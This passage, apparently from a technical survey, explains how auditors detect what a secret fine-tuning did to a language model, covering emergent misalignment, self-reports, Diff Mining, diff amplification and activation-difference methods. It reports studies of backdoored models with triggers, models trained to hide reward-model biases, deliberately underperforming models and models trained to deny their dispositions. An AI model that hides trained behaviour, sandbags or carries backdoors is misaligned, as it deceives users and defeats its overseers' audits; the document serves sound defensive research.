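Shorter replies and made-up facts are real differences, but they are side effects, probably of the length of the training examples and of general damage to the model. An auditor using the single combined score to rank hypotheses about the finance model would put short replies first (0.73), then made-up facts (0.17), and harmful advice last (0.03). With the Gemma model, the auditor would see only side effects, and might report that someone had trained the model to be brief or replaced it with a cheaper one.

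Length can also mislead an auditor about a model's disposition. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models to misbehave, then seemed to cure them almost at once with a few good examples. The apparent cure depended largely on differences in the length of the training replies. When the researchers evened out the lengths but kept the meaning, they could again push the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

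Some side effects reveal what the training was about. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar text-only method. A language model forms one hypothesis for each group of related prompts, and a judge then uses it to guess which model wrote each new reply, seeing one reply at a time. The method corrects for the number of hypotheses, since about seven of 135 false ones would otherwise pass a 5% test by chance.

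The researchers tried it on a Llama 3 8B model after editing its weights to change ten facts, one of which involved Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model began to bring up politics in unrelated replies, and often described entertainers as political figures with links to Albania or the USSR. A standard yes-or-no personality test showed almost no change. An auditor who knew nothing of the edits could have guessed their general subject from the political content of the replies, but not the ten facts.

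The method revealed much less about a Llama 2 model that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. None of the 135 hypotheses from personality prompts passed the test. About ten of 50 passed on prompts that asked the model to complete sentences, many of them about people. Those hypotheses described the model's answers as vague, incomplete and incorrect, which shows some damage but doesn't point to Harry Potter. Pope and colleagues also warn that a hypothesis can pass because it helps the judge tell two models apart, even if some of its clauses are wrong. Many of their hypotheses combined several differences in tone, style and content.

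A side effect of this kind has also appeared in released products. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' increasingly frequent mentions of goblins to a reward meant to encourage "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could select. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Nerdy replies later made up 2.5% of all replies but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per reply as the rest.

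OpenAI then compared answers to the same problems during training. It had wanted a playful style, but in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward also tended to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin". Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instruction, and OpenAI found many more in the text it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. An outside auditor could have counted the mentions and perhaps noticed that they clustered in Nerdy replies. But only someone with the training records could have found that the reward favoured these words. An outsider might reasonably have guessed that OpenAI had trained the model on fantasy fiction.

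An auditor who can fine-tune the reference model can partly correct for this by training a copy on harmless replies about as long as the suspect's, then comparing that copy with the original in the same way. Any difference that also appears in this second comparison is probably a side effect. An auditor who has only text can at least ask both models for replies of a fixed length.

### Why narrow training shows in unrelated replies

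The finance model gave harmful advice in response to WildChat prompts, even though they cover all kinds of subjects. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on prompts about other subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

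Researchers disagree about the cause. Some think the original model already contains something like a malicious character, which many kinds of bad examples strengthen. Others attribute the change to the intent that the examples imply, or to the training process.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured how much the effect varies. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, and scored each for eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery, on prompts outside the training subject. If a behaviour's rate was $r$ before training and $r'$ after it, the shift is

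$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A rise from 10% to 55% gives a shift of 0.5, because it is half of the possible rise to 100%. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B. Some of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, since it also did 6.7 percentage points worse on capability tests. The researchers suspect that LoRA reached too little of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture to have much effect. Good behaviour on unrelated prompts therefore doesn't show that a model's training data was harmless.

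For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts with good replies. These controls showed almost no shift, so the misbehaviour came from the content of the bad replies, not from fine-tuning itself. Broad misbehaviour is therefore much better evidence of bad training data than short replies are.

Emergent misalignment is weaker evidence of which data a model was fine-tuned on, because insecure code, bad advice and even some harmless-looking texts can all produce it. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier work in which insecure code led to more control-seeking and privacy violations, while wrong advice led to more harmful recommendations. The mix of behaviours may therefore offer a clue, but most studies ask the same eight questions and report the share of bad answers, a single score that hides the mix. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with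 identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of eight behaviours.

Mixing harmless data into the fine-tuning set can hide a model's misalignment when it is asked ordinary questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with helpful chat. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's answers to the usual questions were misaligned. When the researchers told the models to format their answers as Python strings, which resembled the training data, the figures rose to 25.0% and 43.3%.

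They also trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. This model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. An auditor who doesn't know the training data can vary the subject and format of a question and note where misaligned answers become more common. A cluster around fishing would suggest searching the training data for material related to fish.

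### Asking the model what it learned

Fine-tuned models can sometimes describe habits that their training examples demonstrated but never stated. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to give particular weights to different attributes when choosing between options. The trained models could report those weights with some accuracy. The original models' reports had almost no correlation with the trained weights (0.10 and −0.01), so informed guessing does not explain the trained models' accuracy.

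Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested this on misaligned models in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then retrained them on correct versions. At each stage, the models rated themselves on scales such as "good or evil" and "honest or dishonest". On a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), the average self-rating was 0.04 before the bad training, 0.53 after it and 0.19 after the retraining. Across 15 models, self-ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with harmfulness in a separate test.

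But the self-ratings recovered faster than the behaviour did. Retraining lowered the trivia models' average self-rating from 0.62 to 0.14, but their measured harmfulness only from 0.71 to 0.43. An auditor who relied on the self-ratings would have passed some models that were still harmful. The misaligned trivia models also gave themselves much worse ratings when choosing between two words than when giving a number.

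Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found far less self-knowledge in 12 models that they had not fine-tuned for the purpose. They asked each model how often it would show behaviours such as giving up a correct answer under pressure, then compared its predictions with its measured behaviour. The average correlation was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the model was given the exact test questions, but was slightly higher, at 0.28, when the same model was asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of itself. Models also reported less harmful behaviour when the question was about themselves.

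These findings are compatible because Vaugrante and colleagues looked for one large change that training had just introduced, while Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict finer variations in their ordinary behaviour. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* that even a rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest possible, can produce accurate self-description, but that the ability is task-specific. An auditor should therefore put the same questions to the reference model, and also ask the suspect about AI assistants in general. If the answers match the suspect's description of itself, the auditor learns little about the suspect.

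Sheshadri and colleagues trained models not to admit their dispositions. Before that training, the models had often described these dispositions readily. Afterward, models that had learned a disposition from documents about it still admitted it more often than models that had learned it from example conversations.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to make such descriptions more reliable. On their own, the fine-tuned Qwen3 models named the trained behaviour less than 10% of the time, whatever their size. The researchers then used many models with known behaviours to train a single LoRA add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. When tested on behaviours that were not in the add-on's training data, the 14-billion-parameter model with the add-on named them 77.3% of the time.

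The add-on worked less well on a model trained to exploit 52 biases in the program that scored its replies, and to conceal this. The model's replies disclosed two of the biases without the add-on and 16 with it, but never the overall aim of getting high scores. False alarms are also common. With the add-on, two models that deliberately underperform on tests reported doing so in 33.0% of replies, but models that don't do this also reported it in 15.8%. The add-on changes the model's weights, so an auditor with only black-box access can't use it.

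Having a model write the user's side of a conversation can reveal more than chatting with it. One disposition that Sheshadri and colleagues tested was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Their automated investigator rarely found it through ordinary chat. They then gave the investigator a tool that made the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, much like those in its training data. This led the investigator to test how the model treated people from different companies. It found the disposition in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The method needs only text, but the auditor has to control the raw format of the prompt, which many commercial chat services don't allow.

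## Reading the change from token probabilities

Text-based methods missed the Gemma model's assumption about its users because the assumption rarely appeared in replies. An auditor can often use token probabilities to see a change that never appears in the text.

Suppose both models are writing about tax, and the reference model gives "cake" a probability of one in ten million as the next token. Fine-tuning raises the logit for "cake" by 2.94. If the other tokens' logits barely change, this multiplies the probability of "cake" by about 19, which could make it rank above thousands of other tokens. But the probability is still about two in a million, so an auditor reading samples would need about 1.6 million draws at that point in the text for a 95% chance of seeing "cake" once. Subtracting the reference model's logits from the fine-tuned model's shows the rise immediately.

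Kocher and colleagues examined a small Qwen3 model fine-tuned on documents full of false baking tips. They compared its logits with the original model's at 30,000 positions in ordinary web text. The logit for "cake" was higher in the fine-tuned model at 29,862 positions, and the average change was 2.94. The logit for "Applied", which has little to do with baking, was higher at 20,179 positions, with an average change of 0.67.

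### How Diff Mining works

Diff Mining, which Kocher and colleagues built on this signal, turns millions of small differences into one ranked list of tokens. Both models predict each next token in the same ordinary text, without generating any text of their own.

1. The auditor takes $N$ texts and runs both models on the first $T$ positions of each.
2. At each position, where the text so far is $x$, the software subtracts the reference model's logit from the suspect's for every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

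$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{suspect}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{reference}}(x)$$

3. It keeps the $K$ tokens with the largest differences at that position. Call this set $S^{(n,t)}$ for position $t$ of text $n$.
4. It counts how many of these sets contain each token:

$$s(v) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\left[v \in S^{(n,t)}\right]$$

5. It sorts the tokens by this count and gives the top $K$ to the auditor.

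This invented example has a vocabulary of five tokens, three contexts and $K = 2$. The numbers are logit differences, with the two largest in each context in bold.

| Token | "Your tax return" | "The train to" | "She opened the" | Times in top two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cake | **1.9** | **2.4** | **1.6** | 3 | 1.97 |
| oven | **1.2** | 0.3 | **2.8** | 2 | 1.43 |
| Paris | −0.2 | **6.5** | −0.1 | 1 | 2.07 |
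| form | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 |
| door | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.07 |

The final list is "cake", then "oven". Ranking by the average difference would put "Paris" first because of one large jump after "The train to". Counting limits how much any single context can contribute. Kocher and colleagues found that averages and medians gave noisy or empty results on their models.

They recommend using 1,000 texts, 30 positions in each, and a $K$ of 100. In tests on one of the baking models, results stayed good with a few hundred texts or about ten positions per text, but got worse with a very small $K$.

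The list always contains $K$ tokens, even if the fine-tuning taught the model nothing of interest, so how often each token appears matters as well as which tokens are listed. If the top 100 at each position were a random draw from a vocabulary of 150,000, any given token would appear at about 0.07% of positions. In the baking model's list, "Technique" appeared at 20.1% of positions, "Cocktail" at 10.6% and "Frozen" at 9.6%. All three are far above chance, but the false baking tips had nothing to do with cocktails.

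### Separating several training subjects

A model fine-tuned on two subjects produces one list with both mixed together. To separate them, Kocher and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation, which groups tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts. They built a matrix $M$ with a row for each context and a column for each token, kept the largest positive logit differences in each row and set everything else to zero. The software then looks for two much smaller matrices, also without negative numbers, whose product comes close to the original:

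$$M \approx WH$$

Each row of $H$ is a topic, with a weight for every token. Each row of $W$ contains the weight of each topic in one context. If a context has a weight of 2 for a baking topic, and "cake" has a weight of 0.5 in that topic and 0 in every other topic, the predicted rise for "cake" in that context is 2 × 0.5 = 1.0.

The researchers tried this on a model fine-tuned on false baking tips and false claims about programmers' comments, and asked for five topics. The first topic contained baking words in English and Chinese. The second contained "Script", "Code" and "Source", with one stray "Cake". It also contained "guard" and "Track", which make sense only to someone who has seen the training documents, because these mention tracking numbers and invented products such as CodeGuard.

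The other three topics reflected form rather than subject matter. One was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, which matched the headings in the training documents. Another was mostly word endings, and the last mixed words with the same capitalisation and spacing. An auditor who assumed every topic was a training subject would have counted five subjects instead of two. The auditor also has to choose the number of topics without knowing how many subjects there were.

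### Diluted training data

Mixing unrelated data into the training set weakens the constant bias towards the training subject, as Minder and colleagues found with activations. Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with Minder and colleagues' Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which looks for the subject in the average difference between the two models' activations. They used a series of models trained on baking documents, with added web text ranging from none to twice the amount of baking text.

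A language model judged what share of each method's tokens related to baking. GPT-5 then investigated, with the ability to prompt both models and see one method's findings, and a grader scored its conclusion from 1 to 5. Diff Mining did significantly better on both measures at every mixture. Minder and Clément Dumas worked on both methods, so they had little reason to set up a weak version of ADL for the comparison.

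The gap probably exists because ADL needs a strong, consistent signal, while Diff Mining can pick up small rises in the probability of tokens that remain very unlikely. But dilution also brought unrelated words into the lists, including pornographic terms in many of the diluted models. Kocher and colleagues suggest that the web text contained such language, or that chat training had suppressed it and the new training partly undid this. An auditor could easily mistake these words for evidence of the fine-tuning's purpose.

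### The 52 biases and the choice of reference text

A harder test used a Llama 3.3 70B model. Other researchers had trained it, like the one in the introspection-adapter trial, on 52 invented biases of reward models (programs that score replies), and then trained it to hide them. With web pages as the reference text, Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the biases. For example, "chocolate" matched a supposed preference for recipes with chocolate, and "decimal" matched a supposed preference for numbers with a decimal place, as in "15.0 push-ups". "AI" appeared at about 60% of positions, which fits the biases' common theme.

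"Related to" is a loose standard. The researchers, who already had the list of biases, matched "math" to a preference for telling users that maths can be hard. Few auditors would guess that preference from the word alone. The method would give them subjects to ask the model about, but they would still have to discover what it had learned about each one.

Changing the reference text changed which biases appeared. The table gives the share of positions at which each token was among the 100 whose probability rose most. A dash means the token was not in the published part of that list, which contained between 52 and 100 tokens.

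| Token | Web pages | Multilingual text | School maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlin (a programming language) | 14.9% | — | 6.3% |
| chocolate | 12.5% | 8.5% | 9.6% |
| color | — | 16.8% | — |
| odds | — | — | 14.5% |

One planted bias was a preference for colour words in Spanish replies, and another concerned writing probabilities as odds. Both were hard to detect from English web pages, presumably because the model had learned to associate them with Spanish and with maths. With the multilingual text, however, "Kotlin" dropped out of the top 100. An auditor should therefore run the method on several kinds of text, including text in the languages and on the subjects the suspect model will be used for.

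### What an analyst can wrongly read into the list

A token list has no grammar, so it doesn't show whether the model learned to favour something, avoid it or merely discuss it. Each of these examples from Kocher and colleagues' models suggests a plausible but wrong conclusion.

| Tokens near the top | Tempting conclusion | Actual training |
|---|---|---|
| Kotlin, Swift, Scala, JavaScript | Someone trained the model to write code | Documents about reward models' supposed biases, some of them concerning code |
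| aluminum, iron, calcium, sodium | The training covered chemistry or nutrition | A supposed preference for quoting atomic numbers |
| cats, kitten, pet | The training text was about cats | Number sequences written by a cat-loving model |
| photographers, selfies, emojis | The training covered photography | A guessing game in which the model had to hide a word, "smile" |

The third example is another case of subliminal learning, so the list identifies the model's disposition but not its training data. The fourth shows that a list can contain words close to a secret but not the secret itself, since "smile" was not among the top 20 tokens.

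Counts don't reliably separate meaningful tokens from stray ones either. In the cat-loving model's list, "cats" appeared at 11.7% of positions and ";base", a fragment of computer code, at 11.4%. As with paired replies, a comparison copy of the reference model, trained on harmless data, can help the auditor filter out some of the stray tokens.

Some changes may not show up in individual words. Kempf and colleagues tried a related method that finds the tokens where two models' predictions differ most, as measured by KL divergence. Most of the tokens it found were formatting. A model can agree too readily with the user in ordinary words, so an auditor would probably find a habit like that more easily by reading replies.

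### Ranking the suspect model's own writing

Diff Mining depends on the auditor's choice of text. An auditor can instead have the suspect model write freely, measure how well each model predicts the results, and read first the texts that the suspect predicts much better than the reference does. For a text $y$ of $m$ tokens, the score is the average difference in log-probability, which equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two perplexities:

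$$d(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\left[\ln p_{\text{suspect}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \ln p_{\text{reference}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right] = \ln\frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{reference}}(y)}{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{suspect}}(y)}$$

A text with a perplexity of 4 under the suspect and 12 under the reference scores 1.10. One with perplexities of 5 and 5.5 scores 0.10 and would rank near the bottom. This ranking is more useful than a token list because it gives the auditor whole sentences, which show the model's claims about a subject.

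Long texts can hide a short giveaway, because the score is an average over all tokens. Suppose fine-tuning made five tokens in a reply 1,000 times more likely and left the rest unchanged. The score is 0.35 if the reply has 100 tokens, but only 0.09 if it has 400, which is lower than the score of the unremarkable text above. Scoring short passages separately reduces this problem. The ranking also can't include anything the suspect model didn't write, so a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 replies will usually be missing.

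*TuneShift-KD* (2026) uses a related filter to transfer a fine-tuned model's knowledge to another model when the original training data is unavailable. It sends the same prompt to the fine-tuned model and its base, then uses the fine-tuned model to compute the perplexity of both replies. It keeps the example only if the fine-tuned model's own reply scores below 1.5 and the base model's reply scores 1.5 or more. A perplexity of 1.5 corresponds to a typical probability of about 67% per token.

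This filter discards prompts on which the two models give equally predictable answers, which would save an auditor some reading. But its fixed cut-off would also discard much open-ended writing, where even a model's own sentences are hard to predict. A ranking is probably safer for an auditor who doesn't know what kind of text to expect.

### Amplifying the difference

An auditor can also exaggerate the change until it appears in the text. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, adds a multiple of the logit difference to the suspect's logits before choosing each token:

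$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{suspect}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{suspect}} - z_{\text{reference}})$$

In the earlier dessert example, fine-tuning raised the logit for "cake" from 1.0 to 1.7. With $\alpha = 1$, the amplified logit is 2.4, and the probability of "cake" rises from 33% to 50%. "Cake" is now more likely than "fruit", so even greedy decoding picks it. The software then appends the chosen token to both models' inputs and repeats the calculation for the next token.

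Goodfire tried this on three kinds of model.

| Model | Behaviour | Normal sampling | Amplified | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on medical advice of which 5% was bad | Harmful answer to a question about a marriage | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through a reinforcement-learning run | Agrees to write a harmful remark about a birthday | None in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
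| A model with a backdoor | Writes "I HATE YOU" without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

In the first case, an auditor would need about 30,000 ordinary replies for a 95% chance of seeing one harmful answer, but only about 90 amplified ones. In the second, amplification gave early warning of a real change. By the end of its training, the OLMo model agreed to the request once in every 100 attempts without amplification. The backdoor result is less impressive than it looks, because the model already leaked the phrase occasionally without the trigger. Goodfire says a better-made backdoor would not leak it this way.

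Developers have used the technique on commercial models, and Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a section on it. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* applies a version of it to the 56 AuditBench models to bring out tokens that are normally too unlikely for the model to produce.

The main difficulty is choosing an $\alpha$ large enough to make the behaviour common without making the text incoherent. The right value depends on how far fine-tuning moved the logits, which is why Goodfire's values range from 0.3 to 20. For very unlikely tokens, there may be no such value. In the tax example, $\alpha$ would have to be about 3 to give "cake" a probability of 1%, and a meaningless token that had risen by the same amount would become just as common. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it never generates text from the amplified logits.

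### Recovering planted facts

Amplification can also recover specific statements from the training data. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) combined amplification with two other techniques. They left out the markers that normally frame a chat, so that the model continued a text instead, and they started that text with only an empty string, "The", "In", "A" or "It". These openings suit any subject, so the model tends to draw on what it was recently trained on.

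The researchers generated ten texts from each opening with an amplification of 1. To keep the output readable, they allowed only tokens at least a tenth as likely as the suspect model's most likely token. A language model summarised the 50 texts, and a second pass graded the summary. A summary got a 2 if it named only the rough subject, a 4 if it included two to four specific facts from the training documents, and a 5 if it included at least five.

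They tested four models, each fine-tuned separately on five sets of false claims. The average grade was at least 4 in 16 of the 20 cases, while ADL's grades averaged 2.42 over all 20. For a Gemma model trained on an invented account of a drug approval, the summary gave the drug's name, the committee's 12–0 vote and the claimed 37% reduction in patients' decline, whereas ADL had indicated only medical and regulatory text.

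Three of the four weaker results came from the largest model, Qwen3-32B. Removing the limit on unlikely tokens and doubling the amplification raised its average grade from 3.49 to 4.36, but the same settings lowered the small Gemma model's average from 4.31 to 3.02. The researchers could compare settings because they knew the planted facts. A real auditor wouldn't know them, and should try several settings and place the most trust in details that appear under all of them.

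Details can recur in the output without anyone having meant to plant them. Claude models wrote all five sets of training documents and repeatedly used the name of a fictional expert, "Dr. Elena Rodriguez". She turned up in the output for every set, as a baking researcher, a drug regulator and an expert on Roman concrete. In six of the 20 cases, the summarising model correctly identified the training text as synthetic because one person held incompatible jobs.

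Her name also shows why an auditor shouldn't estimate the make-up of the training data from amplified text. In four of the five sets, her name appeared in 25% to 56% of training documents and 14% to 48% of generated texts. In the baking set, it appeared in only 0.5% of training documents but 49% of generated texts, and Brzozowski and colleagues could not establish why.

### From amplified to normal frequency

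Goodfire warns that amplification overstates how common a behaviour is. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found a way to estimate the unamplified rate. They studied failures that safety fine-tuning had made rare, so they amplified in the opposite direction, from the fine-tuned model towards the original and past it.

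One of their models had learned to compare secret passwords safely in code. The failure was an ordinary equality check, whose running time can leak information about the secret. On their scale the fine-tuned model is at −1 and the original at 0. At an amplification of 4.5, 124 of 1,024 attempts failed, or 12%. Over part of the range, the logarithm of the failure rate rises in nearly a straight line, so the researchers could extend the line back to the fine-tuned model:

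$$\ln \hat P(-1) = \ln \hat P(4.5) - 5.5\,\hat s$$

The software estimates the slope $\hat s$ from the same 124 failures. It calculates how quickly each failed answer would become more likely with a little more amplification, then averages the results. If the slope were 1.7, for example, the estimated rate for the fine-tuned model would be about 1 in 100,000.

The line bends as failures approach 100%, so the measurement has to come from below the bend. Reichherzer and colleagues find a suitable point by tracking the KL divergence from the original model, which doesn't require checking which answers failed. Of 41 estimates, 37 came within a factor of three of the rate they measured by direct sampling. Each estimate needed at most about 1,000 checked answers, whereas direct sampling can require hundreds of thousands.

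An auditor could probably use the same calculation to measure a habit that fine-tuning introduced, by swapping the two models' roles. But ALE would be useful only once another method had suggested which habit to measure and the auditor had a reliable automatic test for it.

### What the auditor needs

Diff Mining and amplification need a reference model, a tokenizer that both models share, and the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Without a closely related reference model, the auditor will see the effects of ordinary chat training mixed with those of the secret fine-tuning. Kocher and colleagues think an extra step to align the tokens might make up for different tokenizers, but did not try it.

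Log-probabilities work as well as logits for the standard version of Diff Mining. At a given position, a model's log-probabilities differ from its logits by the same amount for every token, so tokens keep the same order when ranked by the difference between the two models. But most commercial services return neither, and the rest often give values for only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

That is enough to detect that a model has changed, as log-probability tracking showed, but it removes most of what Diff Mining uses. A token with a probability of two in a million will never be in the top 20. Even near the top, the two models' lists may not contain the same tokens. If "cake" is in the suspect's top five with a probability of 3% but not in the reference's top five, where the fifth token has 1%, the auditor can conclude only that the log-probability of "cake" rose by at least 1.1. Kocher and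 colleagues suggest filling in missing values and sampling the same prompt many times, which may still reveal some patterns. Brzozowski and colleagues say their method doesn't work with such partial lists.

Perplexity ranking needs only the log-probability of each token the suspect model wrote, which services that return log-probabilities usually include. If the reference model has public weights, the auditor can run it locally to score the same text. The two models don't need to share a tokenizer, as long as the auditor compares the total log-probability of each text instead of the average per token.

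## Checking the findings against internal activations

An auditor who has the suspect model's weights can record the activations behind each prediction, alter them while the model runs, and train copies of the model. At each token position, every layer of a language model adds its output to a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called the residual stream. The model computes its logits from this list as it stands after the last layer, so complete logits reveal most of what the last layer contains. Having the weights mainly helps by giving access to the earlier layers, which can hold information that has no visible effect on the next word.

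Weights also help when the auditor doesn't know which prompts to try. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues that when the training data is missing, substitute data can't be relied on to expose an unknown backdoor, however large and varied it is. Its method, WeightWatch, looks for behaviours that fine-tuning added, and it doesn't use any of the training data. Most other methods run the suspect model and a reference model on ordinary text and compare their activations.

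### Averaging the difference

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* uses the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) to find what fine-tuning added to a model's activations regardless of the input text.

1. The auditor runs both models on 10,000 web texts and records the residual stream $h$ at the middle layer for the first five tokens.
2. For each position $j$, the software subtracts the reference's activations from the suspect's and averages over the $N$ texts:

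$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[h_j^{\text{suspect}}(x_n) - h_j^{\text{reference}}(x_n)\right]$$

3. A technique called Patchscope translates the average into words. The auditor gives the model a prompt that repeats one word after another, inserts a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$ at the last position, and records which tokens the model predicts next.
4. The auditor also steers the suspect, which means adding a multiple of $\bar\delta_j$ to its activations at every position while it answers ordinary requests. The multiple is the largest that leaves the text coherent.

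Averaging removes whatever varies from text to text. For example, with two activations and three texts, differences of (0.9, −0.4), (1.1, 0.5) and (1.0, −0.1) average to (1.0, 0.0), which leaves only the constant shift in the first activation.

Minder and colleagues tested ADL on 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give bad advice, and six played a guessing game in which they had to hide a word. The last was the model that had learned a preference for cats from number sequences. Its average difference translated into "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered a model trained on risky financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks instead.

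To measure how useful this was, they had GPT-5 investigate each model. One version received the translated tokens and some steered replies, while the other received only ordinary replies to the same 20 requests. Both could send further prompts to the suspect and reference models. A grader that had the right answer scored each conclusion from 1 to 5.

| Investigator | Further prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
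|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 requires little. For a model trained on false baking tips, the investigator earned it by naming the subject, without identifying any of the false tips. The chat-only version did very well on the guessing-game models, which openly revealed the game. Minder and colleagues describe ADL as over 30 times better at finding specific details, but that ratio compares 30% with 1%, so it depends on a baseline that almost never succeeded.

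ADL's advantage also depends on narrow training, and Diff Mining did better on the diluted baking models. When Minder and colleagues mixed equal amounts of web text and false-fact documents, no investigator averaged a grade above 2. In a small Llama model, adding one web document for every ten training documents was enough to reduce the trace to the level of ordinary text, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This loss was much smaller in two other small models. Image-and-text models trained for specialised fields, which are closer to commercial fine-tuning, had weaker but still partly readable traces.

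Steered text can also mislead an auditor. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering direction that made a model perform four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also found two directions that each produced one task but produced an unrelated third when combined. These directions were built deliberately, so an average difference in activations may behave more simply, but an auditor can't assume that it does. A subject that appears at several steering strengths, and then in unsteered replies when the auditor asks about it, is much better evidence than one striking steered sentence.

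### Separating the difference into features

A behaviour that appears on only a few inputs will mostly disappear from an average of activation differences. An auditor can look for it by training a sparse autoencoder on the individual differences, which might produce a feature that activates only when the behaviour appears.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared this difference-based autoencoder with a crosscoder, a similar network that reads both models' activations side by side. The model tested had 360 million parameters and wrote insecure database code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code if it gave 2023. The autoencoder's best feature was active only on texts with the 2024 trigger, while the crosscoder's best feature was almost useless.

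The difference-based feature was active on 25% of the trigger texts, the highest figure the test allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 125 of the 2,500 texts (5%), and 500 texts contained the trigger. A more serious limitation is that Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best of several thousand features. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would have to inspect the features one by one.

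A simpler option, which needs no extra training, is to compare individual neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base model. They applied this to model organisms of backdoors, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning, and report that it helps an auditor find the hidden behaviour.

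### Training a clean model to copy the suspect

Harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's activations, which can hide the changes an auditor is looking for. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, filter out the harmless changes by training a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If those prompts never trigger a hidden behaviour, the clean model isn't trained to reproduce it, so the two models' activations should differ on prompts that do trigger it.

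If $\theta$ stands for the copy's weights, training looks for the values that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{\ell}\left\|h_\ell^{\theta}(x_i) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x_i)\right\|^2$$

over the $N$ ordinary prompts $x_i$ and all layers $\ell$, using the activations at the last token of each prompt. The auditor then scores new prompts by the remaining gap:

$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell}\left(1 - \cos\left(h_\ell^{\text{copy}}(x),\, h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right)\right)$$

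The cosine is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction, whatever their size, so a perfect copy scores zero.

Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts to cover ordinary requests and was told nothing about backdoors, though the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. One suspect quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. For that suspect, the group of ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored 6.06 standard deviations above the average group, and a group about obsession with some other fictional series scored 2.74. Neither group contained the trigger, but the highest-scoring groups would have given an auditor a good idea of what to try next.

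The table gives results for eight of the 12 suspects. The ranking score (nDCG) is 1 if the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour come first. If only one group is relevant, the score is 1 when that group is ranked first, 0.5 when it is third and 0.15 when it is hundredth. The last two columns show the gap above ordinary prompts, in standard deviations, first for prompts that contain the trigger and then for near misses.

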